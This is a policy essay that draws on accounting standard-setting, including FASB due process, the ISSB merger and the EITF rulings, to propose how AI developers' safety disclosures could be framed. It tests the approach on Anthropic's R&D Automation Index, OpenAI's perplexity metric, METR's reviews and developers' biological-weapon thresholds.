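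Writing reporting rules for a particular reader doesn't guarantee that the reader benefits. Waymire and Basu rely on a study by Khan and colleagues of share prices around the dates when FASB adopted 138 standards between 1973 and 2009. Prices did not react significantly to 104 of the standards, and the combined effect of all 138 was a statistically insignificant fall of 0.07%. This is a disappointing result for 36 years of rules written for investors, although investors may have anticipated some of the rules, and an average can hide gains at some companies and losses at others.

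### A draft for AI

Each characteristic becomes easier to apply as a question that a reviewer can answer yes or no:

| Characteristic | Question for the reviewer |
| --- | --- |
| Relevance | Could the information change what a person at risk, or someone acting for them, decides to do? |
| Faithful: complete | Does the report include the limits of each result and mark everything the developer left out? |
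| Faithful: neutral | Do unfavorable results get the same prominence as favorable ones? |
| Faithful: free from error | Did the developer apply the method as the report describes it? |
| Verifiability | Could a qualified outsider with access to the evidence reach about the same result? |
| Comparability | Can a reader set the result beside another developer's, or last year's, without correcting for a change in method? |
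| Timeliness | Does the information arrive before the decision it should inform? |
| Understandability | Could a careful reader from outside the field restate the finding and its main limit correctly? |
| Cost | Is the benefit to readers worth the developer's expense? |
| Hazard | Can the developer publish the information without giving real help to an attacker? |

The hazard question has no counterpart in accounting, where publishing a revenue figure may help a competitor but won't help anyone make a weapon.

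Verifiability should be fundamental for AI safety reports, but a strict rule could exclude expert judgments that readers need. The board could allow those judgments and require developers to label every main claim as checked by an outsider, checkable by an outsider, or based only on the developer's judgment.

A reviewer would sometimes struggle to answer even these questions. Neutrality, for example, can be hard to judge. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic disclosed that its monitoring system had blocked 0.002% of the more than a billion decisions its AI agents made in August, which is more than 20,000 blocked actions. Both figures are accurate, and a neutral report would include both.

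### Testing the draft on "Claude leads 26%"

The same disclosure contained Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of the company's AI research and development its own model, Claude, does. The index uses the research group Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher, and none was at AL5.

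IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic measured automation in its AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work logs, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI they used. A separate Claude model assigned the automation level.

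The index passes the relevance test, because legislators deciding how quickly to act would want to know how much of AI research no longer depends on people. But it doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. If Claude led a quarter of the tasks but people still did the slowest ones, progress might hardly speed up. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which reviews an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research, warns that research could also accelerate substantially before AI automates all of it.

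Outsiders can't currently verify the headline figure of 26%, because one Claude model graded work done with Claude, using internal records they can't see. The model might overrate Claude's contribution, or underrate what people did in conversations that left no record. The figure also depends heavily on the boundary between AL3 and AL4, because at least 64% of the work is rated AL3. If a more generous grader moved a tenth of that work up one level, the figure would rise to about 32%.

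Outside researchers could partly check Claude's ratings by rating a random sample of the 378 detailed categories from the same evidence, without seeing Claude's ratings, and publishing how often the two matched. This would take little work, and the outside evaluators that Anthropic has promised to admit could do it.

Comparing results across companies is harder. According to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026), Anthropic believes other labs could reproduce the index with their own data and outside validation. But if OpenAI sorted its work into different categories and used its own model as the judge, a result of 35% might reflect a more lenient judge. A fair comparison would need the same task list, weighting and judge for both companies. Even Anthropic's own trend could shift when the company replaces the judge with a newer model, unless it reruns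 some of the old ratings.

The index is timely, since Anthropic published the August figure in mid-September. Its wording is less successful, because "leads" suggests that Claude decides what to study. The Bloomberg story by Ghaffary describes more than a quarter of the company's research as "driven by" Claude. "Does most of the task under supervision" would be clumsier but closer to the definition.

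### Testing it on perplexity

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers compare their models by a very different measure, perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) also calls for the industry to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that no developer would cross until people can monitor AI behavior better.

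A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. To calculate perplexity, a tester takes a text of N tokens and records the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ N

perplexity = *e*^(log-perplexity)

If a model gave four successive tokens probabilities of ½, ¼, ½ and ¼, its log-perplexity would be 1.04 and its perplexity 2.83. Its average uncertainty would equal that of a choice among 2.83 equally likely options. A model that gave every token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of zero.

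OpenAI published its log-perplexity scores from GPT-3.5 onward. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* lists them as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the level at which models began regularly solving long-standing open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

These scores depend heavily on the test text. OpenAI used a fixed sample of its own computer code that it had kept out of training. Code is often repetitive, so a model may predict it more accurately than the text of a novel. A model trained on other OpenAI code would also have an advantage over an equally capable model from Google, because its training data would include code written in the same style. If OpenAI released the sample for others to use, later models might be trained on it and score well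 because they had memorized it.

The scores also depend on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a 400-character passage equally well, and the logarithms for the whole passage add up to −100 for each. One tokenizer cuts the passage into 100 tokens, giving a log-perplexity of 1.00. The other cuts it into 80 longer tokens, giving 1.25. The 0.25 difference is larger than OpenAI's entire improvement from 0.99 to 0.76. Dividing by the number of characters instead gives both models the same score, 0.25. Mowshowitz (2026), who likes perplexity as one measure among several, raises the possibility in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI changed tokenizers within its own series.

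So perplexity scores also fail on comparability, at least for now. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief made the same objection, and Pachocki concedes that labs use different test data. A standard setter could fix much of this by having an independent tester keep a secret text, replace it regularly and report scores per character. Each time the text changed, the tester would need to run some older models on the new one so that scores could still be compared over time.

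With that arrangement, perplexity would be far easier to verify than Anthropic's index. Two testers with the same model and text should get almost the same number, without having to decide what "leads" means. Perplexity is also timely, because a developer can measure it during training, long before release.

Perplexity's weakness is relevance, since a hospital's security team can do nothing with a score of 0.76. Mint's *Explained* lists further limits that Pachocki admits. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and it misses gains from reasoning step by step, which can make a model much more capable without changing its score. Nobody knows the lowest score that a given text allows, and near that floor a small improvement may accompany a large jump in ability. The link between 0.76 and solving mathematics problems also comes from one company's models, so another developer's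 model might reach the same ability at a different score.

OpenAI seems to accept that perplexity isn't enough by itself. According to A News, it proposed on November 30 that a first threshold use perplexity alongside other evaluations and focus on whether developers can reliably monitor their models. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, notes that the original essay didn't specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. A reporting board could define how to calculate perplexity without taking on the political job of setting the limit. It should also require tests of dangerous capabilities on the finished model, because perplexity describes an earlier stage of training.

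### When the tests conflict

A report can go out of date while outsiders are checking it. METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report addressed the text as of April 27 and the changes METR still expected Anthropic to make. The report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but by then Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

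The same conflict can affect a single number. METR studied Anthropic's pace of development between August and October. Using the company's own capability index, it estimated that progress had become 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had reported a figure of 1.7 in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. METR's figure is more current, but the public can't check the data behind the difference.

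A rule could require prompt publication followed by an outside check. The developer would publish its report no later than the model's release, label the claims that hadn't been checked, and have them checked within a fixed period, say 60 days after release. If the check changed a conclusion, the developer would have to correct the original report, not just mention the change in the next one. For the most dangerous capabilities, 60 days after release is too late, so the check would have to happen before release.

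Completeness can also conflict with safety. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying the material was commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports.

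A framework should separate those two reasons. Helping a competitor may hurt Anthropic's shareholders, but that alone is a weak reason to keep safety information from the public. Helping everyone build dangerous systems faster is a stronger reason. But publishing the same fact can do both, and the developer profits from calling it dangerous. OpenAI faced a similar choice over its perplexity scores and published them, although Pachocki acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer view of the company's position.

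METR's terms with Anthropic offer a partial solution. They allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. An AI standard could require the same of every developer, along with a reason for each redaction. An outsider who had seen the redacted material would check whether the reason was genuine. Readers would still have to trust that person, but they would know where information had been withheld.

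### Whether a framework only provides cover

Ramanna's charge extends beyond one word in FASB's list. He argues that regulators fabricate conceptual stories to defuse criticism, which he calls "conceptual veiling". A board that favors a controversial method can rewrite its principles to fit the method and call the change a clarification. Opponents then argue about definitions, and the board can say that its rules follow from its principles.

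The order of events fits this account. The framework was supposed to guide the rules, but FASB had required companies to report many investments at market value since 1993, 17 years before it dropped "reliability" from the framework. The order also fits a less cynical explanation, that years of arguments over fair value showed the board how badly people misunderstood the old term. Ramanna's claim that the change "also" served to legitimize fair value is consistent with both motives.

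*The pluralistic foundations of conceptual veiling* questions how far Ramanna's account works as a general causal explanation. One episode at FASB can't show that standard setters usually behave this way. A written framework also gives critics evidence to use against the board. Ramanna could show that FASB had dropped reliability from its framework because the board had published its earlier definition. If the board had decided every case on instinct, the change would have been much harder to trace.

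An AI board could face the same temptation if developers pressed it to accept measures that their own models had graded. It could redefine "verifiable" to mean that the developer had documented its method, and Anthropic's index would then pass even if nobody outside the company had checked any of its ratings. The board could make this harder by applying any change in the framework only to projects that start after the change, so that nobody could rewrite a test to get a pending rule through. It could also require that at least one member representing the reports' readers vote for the change.

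## Merging the voluntary frameworks that already exist

An AI board could base its first rule on texts that several organizations have already published on what AI developers should disclose. Sustainability reporting had a similar surplus of voluntary frameworks in 2020. By June 2023, the ISSB, the IFRS Foundation's sustainability board, had merged several of them into two standards.

### The frameworks before 2021

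Suppose a chemical company's plant polluted a river. Under one framework, the company would report the harm to people living downstream. Under another, it would report the pollution only if fines or cleanup costs could affect its profits. A third covered climate risk but not river pollution. The company could choose any of these frameworks, and its competitor could choose a different one.

| Framework | What it covered | What happened to it |
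| --- | --- | --- |
| Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) | A company's effects on the economy, the environment and people | Still separate |
| Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB) | Topics likely to affect profits, in 77 industries | Joined the IFRS Foundation in 2022 |
| Integrated Reporting Framework | How a company's finances and its sustainability connect | Joined the IFRS Foundation in 2022 |
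| Climate Disclosure Standards Board (CDSB) | Climate and environmental information in annual reports | Closed in 2022; its staff and texts went to the IFRS Foundation |
| Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) | Financial risks from climate change | Handed its monitoring work to the ISSB |
| CDP | A yearly questionnaire on environmental data | Still separate |

### From consultation to standards

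On September 30, 2020, the IFRS Foundation's trustees published a consultation paper with three options: do nothing, help the existing bodies work together, or create a sustainability standards board of its own (IAS Plus, *IFRS Foundation consults on establishing a sustainability standards board*, 2020). The trustees' conditions for a new board included enough support from public authorities, enough money and no harm to the foundation's existing work (The Icon, *IFRS body consults setting up new global sustainability standards board*). The foundation received 577 comment letters, according to its feedback statement (IFRS Foundation, 2021).

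The framework bodies wanted more coordination and sent an open letter to the head of the sustainable finance task force at IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators (Deloitte, 2020). The British government and its financial regulators publicly backed the trustees' work in November 2020.

In March 2021, before formally creating a board, the trustees set up a working group to prepare the board's first texts. Representatives of the CDSB, the TCFD, the accounting board, the World Economic Forum and the Value Reporting Foundation (a merger of SASB and the integrated reporting group) spent six months on two prototypes, according to 3BL Media's *Sustainability Disclosures Launched to Support Global Financial Markets*. On November 3, 2021, the trustees announced the ISSB at the UN climate conference in Glasgow and published the prototypes. The IFRS Foundation absorbed the CDSB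 in January 2022 and the Value Reporting Foundation that August, two months later than planned (IFRS Foundation's *Consolidated organisations*).

The ISSB issued its first two standards in June 2023, less than 20 months after its launch. IFRS S1 covers sustainability risks and opportunities in general, and IFRS S2 covers climate. Both keep the TCFD's four headings: governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. The SASB Standards also remain in use. The AI nonprofit Partnership on AI builds on these standards in its draft *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), which explains that S1 requires companies to consider the SASB Standards when deciding what to report.

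The merger reduced the number of competing organizations more than it reduced the differences in what they ask companies to report. The ISSB's standards still leave out an important category, harm that doesn't affect the company itself. Under them, a chemical company that pollutes a river must report the pollution only if it could affect the company's own financial prospects. GRI, which did not join the merger, asks companies to report the effects on people downstream in either case. It signed a cooperation agreement with the ISSB in 2022, and in May 2026 the two said they would look for more disclosures they could share.

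CDP also remains separate but treats the ISSB's climate standard as the baseline for its questionnaire (CDP, *Scaling the standard 2026*, 2026). Many companies still use several frameworks. Of the large American companies that aligned their reports with the ISSB's standards in 2025, 73% also used GRI, according to the Governance & Accountability Institute's *Making the Standards Work Together* (2026).

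### Adoption so far

By July 22, 2026, 35 jurisdictions had adopted the ISSB's standards and another 11 planned to, according to S&P Global's *Where does the world stand on ISSB adoption?* (2026). S&P Global had counted 21 adopters on January 1. The IFRS Foundation (2025) had counted 36 in June 2025, but it included countries still finalizing their plans.

These counts also include places where companies can choose whether to report. Nigeria adopted the standards unchanged but delayed compulsory reporting by a year, to 2028 (Oyerinde and Olatubosun, *Fourteen Months to Go*, 2026). Britain proposed compulsory climate reporting for many listed companies, then decided to let companies skip the standards if they explain why (Legal 500, *The UK's New ISSB-based Sustainability Reporting Rules For Listed Companies*, 2026). Brazil made the same change in June 2026. South Korea instead lowered the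 asset threshold above which listed companies must start reporting in 2028, from 30 trillion won to 10 trillion.

### The American and European retreats

The SEC adopted its own climate disclosure rule in March 2024, after receiving more than 24,000 comments. Three Democratic commissioners voted for it and two Republicans voted against it (AP, *SEC moves to repeal rule that requires companies to report greenhouse gas*, 2026). The SEC suspended the rule a month later because of lawsuits, and in March 2025, under new leadership, stopped defending it in court. On May 29, 2026, the SEC proposed to rescind the whole rule, which had never taken effect. The SEC (2026) argued that it had lacked the authority to write the rule, and that the information's value to some investors didn't justify the cost.

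Some evidence suggests that such rules have an effect. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites research on a British requirement that listed companies report their emissions. The companies then cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers. This probably wouldn't persuade the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, who says disclosure rules should avoid "dictating corporate behavior" and might see the cut as a reason to drop the rule.

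The European Union has its own sustainability standards, which cover both risks to the company and the company's effects on others. Amendments that took effect in March 2026 sharply reduced the number of companies that must use them. The European Commission cited the administrative burden as a reason for the change. Most member states are still drafting the national laws to apply it (Legal 500's *ESG Insights* (2026)).

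Neither retreat repealed an ISSB standard, and 14 more jurisdictions adopted the standards in the first seven months of 2026. American companies can still use them voluntarily, and National Law Review's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate Disclosure Rules* (2026) recommends that option. A standard owned by an independent foundation can survive a change of government in one country. But an AI reporting standard would be more exposed to an American retreat, because so many frontier developers are based in the United States.

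Another risk is that courts may block some required disclosures, as one did in a California case. On November 9, 2026, a federal appeals court let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but blocked requirements to report emissions by suppliers and customers and to publish a climate risk report. Simpson Thacher (2026) explains that the court treated the blocked disclosures as compelled noncommercial speech, which gets stronger constitutional protection. Courts might likewise be more willing to accept a rule requiring AI developers to report how many attempts a model had on a test than one requiring them to describe catastrophic risks. The ruling is preliminary and concerns climate, so this is only a guess.

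### What made the merger possible

Accounting Today's *IFRS Foundation forms International Sustainability Standards Board, consolidates VRF and CDSB* describes the merger as a response to demands from investors and from the securities regulators in IOSCO. Those demands probably gave the framework bodies reason to expect that a new board's text would matter more than their own. IOSCO endorsed the finished standards in 2023, after the merger was complete. The endorsement didn't oblige any country to adopt them, but it signaled support for adoption in the 130 jurisdictions IOSCO represents.

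The ISSB also started with usable text, and the IFRS Foundation hosted it and provided trustees, a Monitoring Board and an established consultation process. Without a single host, the merging bodies would first have had to agree on who would control the combined organization.

Having a shared audience probably mattered just as much. The bodies that joined all wrote mainly for investors, so they could combine their texts without deciding whose needs came first. GRI, which wrote for a wider public, did not join. This suggests that an AI board should choose its audience before it chooses which frameworks to merge.

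### The AI counterparts

Six texts could play a part in a similar merger for AI, though only some of them are reporting frameworks.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety frameworks of 12 companies and finds nine recurring elements. All 12 describe safeguards for released models, and 11 cover protecting a model's weights, the files a thief would need to run it. Nine define dangerous levels of capability, and only seven commit to drawing out a model's full abilities during tests. The counts show whether a policy mentions an element, not how strong the commitment is.

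The Hiroshima Process reporting framework grew out of a code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in 2023. Developers answer a questionnaire about how they manage risks, and the OECD, an intergovernmental organization, publishes the answers. Saeri and colleagues describe the framework as voluntary, self-attested and unverified.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, publishes guidance on testing and managing dangerous capabilities. STREAM, the checklist with 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, is the most specific of the six.

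Partnership on AI's draft, published in July 2026, covers whole companies, including those that use AI but don't develop it. It recommends ten disclosures, under the same four headings as the ISSB's standards, on matters such as board oversight, effects on workers and possible liability. The organization presents the draft as a way to apply existing standards to AI, not as a reporting standard itself, because the ISSB, GRI and EU standards have no separate AI topic.

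In November 2026, six governments and ten AI companies backed the Paris call for AI safety and security. According to BetaKit, the signatories, who include Canada, France, Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to disclose the capabilities, limitations and risks of frontier models and to develop common technical standards. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, and it isn't clear how anyone would enforce the pledge.

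AI therefore has plenty of text to merge but lacks the other two conditions. The Paris call comes closest to the backing that securities regulators gave the ISSB, but it lacks the American government's support. There is also no obvious host. The OECD already runs the Hiroshima questionnaire, but governments control the OECD, and the companies planning SAFA would control that body themselves.

The ISSB could take on AI reporting instead. Its staff have recommended further work on six SASB standards for technology and communications companies, partly because of AI. But the ISSB writes its standards for investors rather than the public.

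### A crosswalk for one disclosure

A crosswalk is a table that shows where different frameworks cover the same item. A useful item to try is whether a model has crossed its developer's threshold for help with biological weapons. The definitions that METR collected in December 2025 differ in ways that matter:

| Threshold | Whom the model helps | Compared with what | How much help counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
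| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Not stated in the definition | It can "significantly help" them make and use a weapon |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with basic relevant training | Tools available in 2021 | "Meaningful" help in creating a known threat |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Groups with low to medium resources | No generative AI | Enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
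| Microsoft, High | People with medium skills, or experts working on a new threat | Not stated in the definition | "Meaningful uplift" |

Suppose a wealthy group with no trained biologists used a model to plan an attack. OpenAI's definition might not cover the group, because even the novices it describes have basic relevant training. Google's might not cover it either, because the group has plenty of money. If the group hired a science graduate, OpenAI's definition could apply while Google's still might not. Two developers could therefore report different results for equally dangerous models while each followed its own policy.

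The six texts contribute different parts of a common disclosure:

| Text | What it has on this item | What a board could take |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's comparison | Companies' thresholds side by side | Fields for who gets help, the baseline and the amount of help |
| STREAM | Criteria for reporting the tests behind the judgment | Fields for the evidence |
| Partnership on AI's draft | A question about which thresholds trigger action by executives or the board | A field for who decided |
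| Hiroshima Process framework | Questions about how a developer identifies and evaluates risks | An international place to publish answers |
| Frontier Model Forum guidance | Advice on testing for dangerous capabilities | Shared terms for test methods |
| Paris call | A pledge to disclose capabilities and risks | Political support |

A board could combine these into one item: *State your threshold, including whom the model would help, compared with what, and how much help counts. Say whether the model has crossed it, or that you cannot tell. Describe the tests behind that judgment and name the person or committee that made it.* OpenAI could copy its baseline from its framework, but Anthropic would have to state one.

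The item lets each developer set its own threshold, as do the European and Californian rules that METR quotes. Readers still couldn't treat "not crossed" at OpenAI as equivalent to "not crossed" at Google, but they could see why.

### Which text to adopt first

STREAM is the best place to start. Its criteria concern what a report should contain, so a board could adopt them with few changes. Reed and colleagues have tried them on three developers' reports and found specific gaps. Partnership on AI's draft looks more like an ISSB standard, but a developer could make all ten of its disclosures without giving a score on any biological test. The draft would be more useful for companies' annual reports.

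STREAM's main limitation is its scope. Criteria such as the model version and scoring method would carry over to hacking tests, but a board would also need to ask about the harness, the number of attempts and any cheating. The board could then adopt METR's nine elements as common headings for safety frameworks. These are less urgent because they would make the policies easier to find and compare but would not show whether a test result was sound.

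A board could adopt STREAM without absorbing the people who wrote it. The CDSB had little reason to continue once the ISSB took over its work, whereas METR and the Frontier Model Forum have other work to do. Absorbing METR would do harm, because the same body would then write the reporting rules and test the models.

In October 2026 the ISSB proposed disclosures about nature that draw heavily on a separate task force's framework, according to Legal 500's *Global Sustainability & ESG Insights* (2026). It would issue them as a "practice statement", which companies can ignore and still comply with the ISSB's standards, unless their own government makes it compulsory. An AI board could start cautiously by publishing STREAM the same way and seeing which criteria developers struggle to meet before making any of them binding.

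Adopting existing text can also carry over its gaps. SASB published its standards in 2018 without an AI topic, and the ISSB is still revising them a few industries at a time. The ISSB took about six months to draft its nature proposals after choosing their form, and the comment period runs until February 2027. If an AI board worked at that pace, developers could change their test methods before it finished adopting an existing checklist.

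## Writing a reporting rule by the full procedure and by the fast one

FASB took 12 years to write its standard on revenue and about four months to write one for investment funds in 2026. Both went through due process, the fixed public steps that a standard setter follows before a rule becomes final. These steps take time, but they let people outside the board find mistakes while the rule is still a draft. Accounting boards have also given urgent questions to small panels of experts, which work faster and sometimes get the answer wrong.

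### From request to review

FASB's *Rules of Procedure* (2011) describes most of the steps:

1. Anyone can ask the board to take up a problem. The members vote on whether to add it to their agenda.
2. The staff research the problem. On a hard topic, FASB may publish a discussion paper and collect comments for at least 30 days.
3. The members debate the options in meetings that the public can watch.
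4. FASB publishes an exposure draft, with the proposed wording, the reasons for it and the arguments of any member who voted against it.
5. Anyone can send a comment letter, which goes into a public file. The comment period usually lasts at least 60 days for a major change and 25 for a narrower one. FASB can also hold public hearings.
6. The members reconsider the draft in light of the comments, again in public.
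7. They vote by written ballot. A rule needs four of the seven votes, and the final text names the dissenters and prints their reasons.
8. Companies apply the rule from its effective date. FASB later checks how major standards are working, a step known as post-implementation review, and anyone can ask it to re-examine a rule.

FASB's parent foundation has changed some of these steps to make the board faster or slower. According to the SEC Historical Society's *The Richard C. Adkerson Gallery*, a rule originally needed five of seven votes. The foundation lowered this to four in 1977, raised it again in 1991 to slow controversial standards, and went back to four in 2002. In 2008 it cut the board to five members and let the chair alone set the agenda, to make FASB "more nimble", CFO reported. But the foundation restored the two seats in 2010, and in 2013 it returned agenda decisions to a majority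 vote, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *New agenda process seeks transparency for FASB, GASB* (2013).

*Saying No in Standard Setting* finds that more than half of the 163 standards FASB issued between 1973 and 2007 passed with at least one member dissenting. Members who came from companies or universities dissented more often than former auditors.

The IASB's procedure is similar but usually slower. Its comment period is normally 120 days, according to IAS Plus' *IASB due process*. A committee of trustees can approve a period as short as 30 days, and anything shorter needs the consent of 75% of the trustees. After reading the comments, the IASB must consider whether its changes to the draft are large enough to publish it for comment again. It must also review each major new standard after companies have used it for at least two years.

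### What takes the time

FASB began its revenue project in 2002 and worked on it with the IASB. The boards wanted a single rule for software subscriptions, building contracts, phone plans and almost everything else that companies sell. They published a discussion paper in 2008 and an exposure draft in 2010, which drew almost 1,000 letters. They published a revised draft in 2011 and issued the standard in May 2014. American public companies had to start using it in 2018.

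The 2026 standard for investment funds is much narrower. It covers how a fund should value shares that it has agreed not to sell for a certain period. FASB added the project to its agenda in May and reached tentative decisions in June, according to Mondaq (2026). FASB issued the standard on September 9, according to Deloitte's *Key Dates*.

| Standard | Work began | Issued | Applies to years starting after |
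| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 2002 | May 2014 | December 15, 2017 |
| Environmental credits | After a 2021 consultation | May 2026 | December 15, 2027 |
| Funds' restricted shares | May 2026 | September 2026 | December 15, 2027 |

Where a standard sets different dates for different companies, the last column gives the date for public companies. FASB's project on environmental credits, such as permits to emit carbon, is probably more typical than its project on revenue. Bloomberg Law's *Financial Accounting Board to Craft an Agenda Tied to Feedback* (2024) traces the environmental credits project to requests that FASB received in 2021. FASB extended the comment period on its draft to April 15, 2025, according to Deloitte's *FASB Holds November 6 Meeting* (2024), and took another 13 months to finish.

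The number of industries and old rules that a standard affects seems to contribute more to these delays than public comment does. Even a 120-day comment period would have taken up less than 3% of the 12 years FASB spent on its revenue standard. Companies also get time to prepare. For the investment fund standard they get about 15 months, far longer than FASB took to write it.

### Who writes the letters

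Apart from lobbying legislators, outsiders influence a rule mainly by writing comment letters. Companies and audit firms write most of the letters, since a new standard directly changes their work and they employ people who can analyze a long draft. The largest audit firms alone sent an average of about six letters on each draft that Allen and Ramanna studied. There were never more than eight such firms during the study period, so most of them must have commented on most drafts.

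Companies commenting on proposed rules often write about their own costs. When FASB proposed exempting more contracts from its rules on derivatives, Ford and the drug maker Eli Lilly wrote in support. In a letter quoted by CFO Dive, Lilly said the exemption would reduce its paperwork. That may be a good reason to change a rule, but an investor might have cared more about losing information about the exempted contracts.

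Investors write few comment letters, so FASB contacts them directly. FASB (2024) counted more than 1,750 "investor interactions" since its first report on the subject in 2021. The number is a poor measure of investors' influence, because a short call and a detailed review of a draft might each count as one interaction.

Even a complete count of letters wouldn't show how many people share each view. In 1977 the accountants' institute had about 130,000 members, but a committee of 15 considered FASB's drafts. The committee did not claim that its positions represented the members' views, according to a document in the archive of the SEC Historical Society (1977).

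An AI board would probably have the same problem, and to a greater degree. OpenAI and Google can assign lawyers and engineers to answer every draft, while a hospital's security team may not have time to respond. The board's staff should interview such readers during the comment period and file the interview notes publicly with the letters. They should also weigh the arguments instead of counting the letters, particularly now that anyone can use a language model to write a thousand of them.

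### The expert panels

FASB created the Emerging Issues Task Force in 1984 because its normal procedure could be too slow for new problems. The panel's members, mostly from audit firms and some from large companies, took up narrow questions that existing rules didn't clearly answer. *FASB Rolling out New Process Next Year* (Lugo, 2023) reports that the panel once handled 30 to 40 issues in some years and that its decisions took effect right after its meetings.

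In 2001, a decision needed the agreement of at least 11 of the panel's 13 members, according to PLANSPONSOR's *FASB Task Force Focuses on Attack Impact* (2001). The SEC Historical Society, describing the rules in 2012, says a decision could have no more than three objectors and needed FASB's ratification.

The panel now has less power. It chooses its own topics and decides by majority vote, but it can only make recommendations. FASB then has to decide whether to act, publish a draft and consider the comments. *FASB Selects 11 Professionals to Sit on Emerging Issues Task Force* (Bramwell, 2024) reports that FASB appointed 11 new members on April 3, 2024. Judging by the list in The Accountant, five came from audit firms, three from companies and three from firms that analyze or rate companies.

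One of the panel's current topics is how data center operators account for electricity contracts. These contracts last up to 20 years, and under present rules many operators have to record them at fair value, so changes in power prices affect their reported profits. The panel took up the question in December 2025 and recommended a narrower rule in June 2026, according to Deloitte's *Summary of the June Meeting of the Emerging Issues Task Force* (2026). FASB still had to decide whether to add the project to its agenda. The panel can save the board some research, but it no longer provides answers within weeks.

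The IASB's counterpart, the IFRS Interpretations Committee, usually responds to a question with an "agenda decision", in which it explains why the rules don't need to change and how they apply. It publishes a tentative version for 60 days of comment, and the IASB can block the final one. An agenda decision can't add a requirement, but companies are expected to change their accounts if it shows they have misread a standard.

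### The September 11 ruling

Within days of the September 11, 2001 attacks, companies needed to know how to present their losses, because the third quarter was about to end and they would soon have to publish figures. Accounting rules allowed an "extraordinary item", a separate line near the bottom of the income statement for events that were both unusual and infrequent. An airline that used it could show its normal business separately from the cost of the attacks.

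The Emerging Issues Task Force met on September 20 and tentatively agreed that some direct losses from the attacks should count as extraordinary, according to Investment Executive's *Accounting body disallows use of extraordinary items for terrorist attacks*. It planned to post a draft on September 26 and finish two days later. But as the members worked out the details, they found that they couldn't reliably separate direct losses from indirect ones. Airlines had lost revenue while they were grounded, and lost revenue isn't a cost that a company can list. On September 28 the panel barred the extraordinary label for any effect of the attacks. CFO reported that the panel announced the ruling on October 1 and that it took effect immediately.

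Companies could still show unusual costs on a separate line within their normal operations and explain them in a note, according to CFO's *Getting the Martians Off the Street* (2001). *FASB rules on attacks* (Isidore, 2001) quotes the analyst Chuck Hill, who feared that this would make it easier to blame the attacks for all sorts of losses. The panel's chairman, Timothy Lucas, replied that an extraordinary item would have raised the same questions, because it could never have captured the whole effect.

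Hill's worry was reasonable, but the ruling gave companies one answer before they reported, which mattered most at the time. That answer didn't depend on a distinction that their auditors would have drawn differently from one another. The ruling also held up, and FASB abolished extraordinary items altogether in 2015.

### The energy-trading guidance

Three years earlier, the same panel had handled a harder question with worse results. In November 1998, after discussing the question at four meetings over six months, the panel decided how companies should account for contracts to trade gas, electricity and other energy. FASB's *EITF 98-10* (1998) required companies to mark these contracts to market, which means recording them at current value and counting any change as profit or loss. If a contract had no market price, the company had to estimate its value from "the best information available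 in the circumstances".

Suppose a trader agreed at the start of 1999 to sell a factory one million units of electricity a year for ten years, at $50 each. Nobody was yet quoting a price for electricity to be delivered in 2008, so the trader had to guess what it would pay for the power. If it expected an average of $40, it could record a profit of $100 million, ignoring interest, before delivering anything. If it expected $45, it could record $50 million. An auditor would have struggled to prove either guess wrong.

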